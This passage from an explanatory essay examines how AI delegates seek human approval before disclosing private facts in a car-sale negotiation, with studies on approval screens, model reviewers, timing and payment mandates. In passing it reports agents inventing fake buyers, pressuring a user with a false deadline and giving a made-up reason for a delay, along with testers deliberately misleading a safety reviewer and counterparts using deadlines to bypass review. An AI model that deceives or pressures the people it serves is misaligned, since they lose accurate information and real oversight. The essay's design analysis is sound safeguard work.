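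A plan also can't anticipate everything. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise between a single check at the end and constant checking. Their method estimates how long people take to confirm a step, find an error, correct it and redo the work, then places checks to minimise the total time. In a study with 48 participants, 81 percent preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time. The calculation assumes people can go back and fix an error, but Dana can't take back a disclosure. Her checks therefore belong just before the messages that would release a secret, even where that takes longer overall.

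Batching keeps the individual decisions but presents them together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them all and accepts or rejects them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less of the user's time and matched the usual success rate. YoloFS still stops the agent before it reads a sensitive file, because a later review can't undo the read.

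The same division would suit Dana. Her delegate can save up changes to the listing for one review in the evening, since she can reverse most of them. It can also hold messages that contain private facts, provided it sends none of them until she has answered. Seeing those messages together might help her notice that three strangers have all asked when she will be away. But buyers have to wait, and a list of thirty messages above an "approve all" button encourages her to approve them without reading, which is the habit batching should prevent.

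### Making each request clearer

Better approval requests directly address users' lack of understanding, and Hossain and colleagues measured how much they help. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

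The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
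| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked and summed up in a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the size of that reduction was uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When unsafe requests depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether or not they saw the statement.

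People took about twice as long to decide on the clearer requests as on those with the short description, and they rated the work as much more demanding (43.0 against 27.3 on a standard workload scale). Over a hundred requests, the extra 17 seconds per request add up to 28 minutes. That effort could cause fatigue too. The experiment couldn't detect this, because 12 decisions are too few and half the requests were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. For Dana, the fuller screen makes most sense for the few requests that involve her address or her health.

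### Letting a model review the requests

A second model can do most of the reviewing without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in approval requests with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that needed no approval, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. The reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases, so only 3 questions reached a person.

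Products have moved quickly toward automatic review. In April 2026, the analysis of agent security found no product that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. The user is still consulted if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

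A model that reviews an agent's actions can misjudge what the user has authorised. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17 percent. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Meta's "Allow Always" setting led to a similar dispute over Robb's address, because he had approved replies and the system treated that approval as sufficient. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers also found ways to deliberately mislead OpenAI's reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

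Disclosures may be harder to review than commands. A model can recognize from general knowledge that wiping a disk is dangerous, but it needs Dana's rules to recognize that $9,000 is a secret. It may also need the buyer's messages. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't receive outside text or the agent's explanations, so neither can mislead it. A reviewer with the same restriction would find nothing wrong with "Yes, that's fine", even if Victor had just asked whether Dana would take $9,000. Showing the reviewer Victor's question would solve that problem, but it would also give him a way to influence the reviewer.

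Even with model review, Dana would still get some approval requests, and she would need to know whether she was reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Dana's delegate could occasionally show her a test message that names her clinic, on a screen that can't send anything. These tests would have to be rare because each one uses up some of her attention. If she approved the test message, the delegate could stop asking her about medical facts for the day and withhold them all.

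## Waiting for approval while a negotiation runs

A careful answer to an approval request is useless if the buyer has already left. Two AI delegates can exchange offers within seconds, while the people behind them may be asleep, driving or at work. In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) show how long people take when they bargain for themselves, using about a million exchanges between eBay buyers and sellers from 2012 and 2013. The median seller took 0.8 to 2 hours to accept an offer and 1.3 to 1.8 hours to reject one, depending on its size. These figures exclude the offers, in about 22 percent of all exchanges, that lapsed because nobody answered within eBay's 48-hour limit.

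Many tasks allow for such a wait. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66 percent of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Most did background work, such as preparing insurance approvals for doctors. Voice agents were an exception because they have to keep pace with a conversation. Whether Dana's delegate can wait depends on the buyer. A buyer who writes one email a day won't notice an hour's delay, but a buyer's delegate comparing five cars may settle on another one within a minute.

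### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a buyer called Omar has his own delegate. At two o'clock on Tuesday, it asks Dana's delegate which garage looked after the car, because Omar wants to ring the mechanic before raising his offer. None of Dana's rules covers the garage's name, so her default applies and her delegate has to ask her. The mechanic knows about Dana's medical treatment and likes to talk, so sharing even a harmless-sounding name could lead to Omar learning about it.

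| Time | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00:00 | Omar's delegate asks for the garage's name | The question is buried in a message about tyres, and Dana's delegate answers it without checking her rules |
| 2:00:03 | Dana's delegate looks for a rule and drafts a reply | It treats the name as part of the service history, which it may share |
| 2:00:05 | The software sends Dana an approval request | Her phone is off, or the request sits below ten others |
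| 2:40 | Dana opens the request | She is in a waiting room and forgets what the mechanic knows |
| 2:41 | She taps "allow" | Omar's delegate has written again, so the reply no longer fits the conversation |
| 2:41 | The reply goes out | Omar bought another car at 2:25 |

If new messages from the buyer cancel an approval, a buyer's delegate that writes every ten seconds can cancel Dana's approval before she has finished reading. The software could instead hold Omar's new messages until the approved reply has gone out, then let Dana's delegate answer them in order.

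Designers of agent software have mostly concentrated on preserving the agent's work while it waits for approval. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, pauses the agent at the sensitive step and saves the session until the person responds. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system for businesses in which the agent receives an estimated waiting time and can do other work. After approval, the system resumes the action where it stopped, with the same details. That suits a purchase order, which shouldn't change while a manager considers it, but in a negotiation the delegate also needs to check whether the reply still makes sense.

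### Telling, withholding or asking

Dana's delegate has three choices. It can give Omar the name immediately, decline to give it, or ask Dana. If withholding the name counts as zero, the other two choices are worth

tell = *V* − *pH*

ask = (1 − *l*) × [(1 − *p*)*V* + *p*(1 − *q*)(*V* − *H*)] − *lB* − *k*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | What Dana gains if Omar learns the name | $200 |
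| *p* | Chance that she would object to his learning it | 0.2 |
| *H* | Harm if he learns it and she would have objected | $1,200 |
| *q* | Chance that she catches an objectionable disclosure when asked | 0.8 |
| *l* | Chance that she loses the deal while Omar waits | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| *B* | What the deal with Omar is worth to her, compared with losing it | $300 |
| *k* | Cost of interrupting her | $5 |

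Telling Omar is worth 200 − 0.2 × 1,200 = −$40, so the delegate shouldn't do it without asking Dana. The square bracket gives the value of asking if Omar stays. Dana has no objection 80 percent of the time, which contributes $160. In another 4 percent of cases, she would object if she noticed the problem, but she misses it. Each miss costs $1,000, which reduces the average by $40, so the bracket comes to $120.

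With a 10 percent chance of losing the deal, asking is worth 0.9 × 120 − 30 − 5 = $73, so the delegate should ask. With a 30 percent chance, it is worth 0.7 × 120 − 90 − 5 = −$11, so the delegate should withhold the name. Asking stops being the better choice when *l* reaches about 27 percent.

That limit depends on how well Dana reads her requests. If approval fatigue lowers *q* from 0.8 to 0.3, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of losing the deal is below about 5 percent. The limit also depends on how likely she is to object to sharing the fact. If that chance is 10 percent instead of 20 percent, telling Omar without asking is worth $80, and asking is better only when *l* is below about 16 percent. A long wait can therefore be a reason to withhold a risky fact or to share a safer one without asking.

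The formulas assume that Omar will keep bargaining if the delegate declines to disclose something. This is plausible for a garage's name but not for Dana's address, since nobody can collect the car without it, so withholding the address would have its own downside. The formulas also assume that Dana never refuses a disclosure she would have been happy with, that Omar is equally likely to leave whether or not she would object, and that he learns nothing from the wait. Finally, they express harm in dollars, which is easier for a lower price than for gossip about her health.

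### How often buyers leave

No published study appears to have measured how often a live negotiation fails because an AI delegate is waiting for approval. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared delegates that worked from written instructions with delegates that could consult a user, who also had to consent to the final deal. In 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, the parties with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average, though only 1.4 percent more in a used-car sale. But the user was a language model, and the games limited the number of turns, not the time, so the study shows how much consultation can help when waiting carries no penalty.

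Without a measurement, Dana can estimate *l* from two averages. If she takes *W* minutes to answer and a buyer waits *T* minutes before leaving, then

*l* = *W* / (*W* + *T*),

provided that both times vary at random and that a buyer who has already waited is no more likely to leave in the next minute. In the garage example, asking beats withholding if buyers wait more than about 2.7 times as long as Dana takes. If she averages 40 minutes, they need to wait an average of about an hour and three quarters. If Omar's delegate waits an average of 30 seconds, she would have to answer in about 11.

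Experiments with markets of AI agents suggest that slow sellers could lose many sales. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but even then it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third only 13.3 percent. At those rates, a contractor whose proposal slipped from first to third while its agent waited for approval would lose nearly four-fifths of the sales it would have won by being first.

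That is far above Dana's limit of 27 percent, but the comparison is loose. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer to compare offers. The result also concerns opening proposals, while Omar has already started bargaining and has some reason to stay. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people in control of high-stakes transactions, but their experiment didn't have a person approve proposals.

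The eBay data suggest that human buyers are more patient. Buyers were less likely to make a second offer if the seller had taken longer to reject the first, but the share who made one stayed between about 13 and 15 percent over the first two hours. Cotet and colleagues looked for signs that buyers had lost patience or interest but found none, so the delay may not have caused even this small drop.

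Project Deal doesn't help estimate *l* either. Anthropic gave the agents their turns in random order, so answering quickly brought no advantage, and no agent had to wait for a person. A better experiment would put real people behind the delegates and vary how long the counterparts wait. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists some of what researchers should record, including how long approvals take, how often people refuse, and what the agent does during the delay. They would also need to record which buyers left and why.

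### Deadlines as pressure

A counterpart can also deliberately shorten the wait by setting a deadline. If Dana's response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 40 minutes, the chance that she misses a deadline of *D* minutes is *e*^(−*D*/40). She would miss a one-hour deadline 22 percent of the time and a 15-minute deadline 69 percent of the time. In the original example, withholding the name is better than asking and waiting if the deadline is shorter than about 52 minutes.

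Dana misses a useful disclosure as a result, but a deadline can do more harm when the fact seems safer. Suppose the delegate thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she would object, and it always takes the choice with the highest expected value. It asks her when there is plenty of time, but with less than about 73 minutes it tells Omar without asking. Omar could therefore learn such facts without Dana's review by adding "I need to know within the hour" to his questions.

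The deadline may be false. In the games run by Pan and colleagues, some agents threatened to turn to other buyers who didn't exist. Dana's delegate can't easily check such a claim, and if it believes the claim, its estimate of *l* rises. A simple safeguard is to let a deadline switch the delegate from asking to withholding, but never to telling.

Dana's own delegate can also pressure her. One agent told its user that it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. If an approval request shows a deadline, the software should therefore copy it from the buyer's message and label it as the buyer's claim, as in "Omar's agent says he will decide by three", so that Dana knows why she might need to hurry but can still doubt the deadline.

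### What a pause gives away

A counterpart can learn something from how long a reply takes. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found in laboratory bargaining that buyers took longer to reject an offer when they were giving up more by refusing it. Similarly, eBay sellers who took longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept the second, even after allowing for its size. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, give a general theory of what response times can reveal about hidden quantities such as willingness to pay.

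A delegate working alone can avoid this leak by taking the same time over every offer, but approval requests bring the leak back. If Dana has to approve each price, her hesitation over $9,050 shows that the offer is close to her limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* lists response time among the ways a negotiator can reveal urgency, but the randomness it adds to offers doesn't disguise their timing.

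The pause also shows which questions needed approval. Under Dana's policy, her delegate can answer a "tell" question or decline a "never" question within seconds, and only an "ask" question takes 40 minutes. Omar's delegate could send a long list of questions and note which ones cause a delay. The delays would reveal which subjects Dana hasn't settled and where a persuasive reason might win her approval.

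A uniform delay would remove this signal by making every reply take equally long. But to cover 90 percent of Dana's answers, each reply would have to wait about 92 minutes, even a reply to "is it still for sale?" Delaying only some replies at random adds less waiting but hides less. Suppose one question in 20 needs approval and the delegate also delays a fifth of the others. A delayed reply then has about a 21 percent chance of involving an approval, compared with 100 percent if the delegate delayed only the questions that need approval.

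Dana could instead announce in the listing that her delegate answers questions about the car immediately and personal questions at one and seven o'clock. A delay would then show only that Omar had asked something personal, which he already knows. Buyers in a hurry might still go elsewhere, and the delegate would have to send its refusals at the same times as its answers.

### Refusing on timeout and buying time

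A delegate can wait for a person's decision for a while and then decide alone. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe agents that plan a sequence of moves. An agent can hand a decision to a person, get more time by changing the arrangements with everyone else, and take the decision back if no answer comes. They used this method for over six months in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California. If the system couldn't determine whether a researcher would reach a meeting on time, it could ask the researcher, delay the meeting, or decide by itself.

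Dana's agent would ask her, send Omar a holding reply, and withhold the name if she hasn't answered by a set time. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* describes a similar process in business software. The company's agents wait five minutes by default for the person they are talking to, then ask a second approver, who has 60 minutes. If nobody answers, the agent gets a refusal and continues without taking the action. Dana could name her friend Ruth as the second approver, but Ruth would then see the private facts she was being asked to let the agent share.

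Refusing on timeout helps because it keeps the buyer from leaving while he waits. The table uses the original figures, and Dana again takes 40 minutes on average. In the last column, the delegate waits until just before Omar's deadline, then declines to name the garage.

| Omar's deadline | Chance that Dana misses it | Ask and keep waiting | Ask, then refuse just in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5% | $94 | $109 |
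| 1 hour | 22% | $21 | $88 |
| 15 minutes | 69% | −$174 | $33 |

With a timeout, asking is worthwhile even at 15 minutes, because a missed request does nothing worse than interrupt Dana. This holds only if the delegate knows the deadline and Omar accepts a refusal. If he will buy only after speaking to the mechanic, Dana loses the sale whether the delegate refuses or doesn't answer.

A timeout should never count as permission to disclose. If it did, a buyer could get a fact by asking for it while Dana was asleep. The approval request also has to expire when the timeout is reached.

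A holding reply can persuade Omar to wait longer. If "I'll check and reply by six" cuts the chance of losing him from 30 to 15 percent, asking for approval is worth $52 instead of −$11. The delegate shouldn't invent a reason for the delay, as Muse apparently did when it told Usman that the seller had got "tied up". Dana could approve a few truthful holding replies in advance. The delegate should also request enough time in a single message, since Scerri and colleagues point out that one longer delay can do less harm than repeatedly handing a decision back and forth. However, their agents dealt with colleagues who shared a goal, whereas a counterpart in a negotiation may treat a holding reply as a sign that the subject is sensitive. The delegate should therefore send one after every personal question, including those it will later refuse to answer.

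The delegate can also ask Dana earlier. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, answering a question and waiting. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. When Omar first mentions the car's servicing, Dana's delegate could ask her whether it may name the garage, and discuss mileage and tyres in the meantime. If Omar never asks for the name, the delegate will have interrupted Dana unnecessarily.

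The model also shows that the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. If four buyers want answers, going in order of arrival may put the most patient one first. In simulations, a method that accounted for how tasks delay one another had average costs 18 to 31 percent lower than three standard rules for when to ask. But Wang and colleagues treat delay as a steady cost, and no task in their model disappears because an answer came late, so Dana's software would also need to estimate which buyer is about to leave.

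### Deciding before the talks begin

Dana can avoid the wait by approving a series of disclosures in advance. Her delegate might first say only that a local garage serviced the car. Once a verified buyer has offered at least $9,500, it could send the mechanic's written report with the garage's name removed. After the buyer pays a deposit, it could name the garage. Code can check each of these conditions in a fraction of a second, so a short deadline gives Omar no advantage.

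The conditions have to require more from the buyer than an offer that can be withdrawn. Omar can offer $9,500, read the report and withdraw, but he is less likely to pay a deposit just to learn the name of a garage. Dana should also limit how many buyers can reach each step and set a time for the permission to end, so that it doesn't cover more disclosures than she intended.

People may not prepare such steps even when it is easy. eBay let sellers set one price above which it would automatically accept an offer and another below which it would automatically reject one, but 62 percent of sellers set neither. Some may not have known about the feature, and others may have wanted to judge each offer as it came, much as most participants in Yan's experiment chose "ask" over a firm rule.

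A conversation before the talks could replace some of this planning. In results from Pan and colleagues, earnings rose 7.0 percent when the simulated user took a full part only at the start and then sent neutral messages, about half the 13.7 percent gain when the user took part throughout. Earnings didn't rise when the user sent only neutral messages from the start. These figures measure earnings, so they don't show whether early instructions also protect private facts.

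Project Deal shows what can happen when the opening interview is the only guidance. An employee named Rowan asked for a delegate that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. When the delegate advertised for a bicycle, it said it had up to $100 to spend. This may have revealed little, since every participant started with a $100 budget, but Rowan had no chance to remove the figure before sellers saw it. Anthropic also found that telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what people paid or, after adjusting for their higher asking prices, on what they received. Before the talks, Dana's time is probably better spent deciding which facts to release and when than choosing a bargaining style.

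### Payment limits signed in advance

Online payments have a similar problem. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, writes that today's payment infrastructure assumes a person is present at checkout. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents that also works when no person is present.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. If the user is absent, they sign a set of limits beforehand, and the agent later signs the specific purchase. Fixed code, not a language model, must check that the purchase falls within the limits. A language model also can't run the screen on which the user signs.

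AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the amount, the sellers, the dates, the number of payments and the total budget. In its worked example, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour. The agent signs a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the user signs the limits. The times are illustrative, but the example shows how an agent can act at its own speed within limits a person approved. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

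Dana could sign limits on disclosures in the same way, but enforcing them would be harder. A payment company can refuse a purchase that exceeds the limit, but no outside company has to approve a message before Omar can read it, so Dana's own software would have to check every message before sending it. Reusing a permission to disclose is also riskier than reusing a permission to buy, because Dana can't undo a disclosure. Under AP2, an agent can try another purchase after a seller or payment company rejects the first, because no money has changed hands.

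Signed limits can also reveal a secret, because whoever checks a limit has to see it. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring the agent to show only the limits needed for each check, and by sending the payment limits to payment companies instead of the merchant. But it also allows one company to play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could learn, after agreeing on $199, that the customer would have paid $200, and could use that figure next time. If Dana signed a permission to sell for $9,000 or more, a service on her side would have to check it and tell Omar only that the sale was valid.
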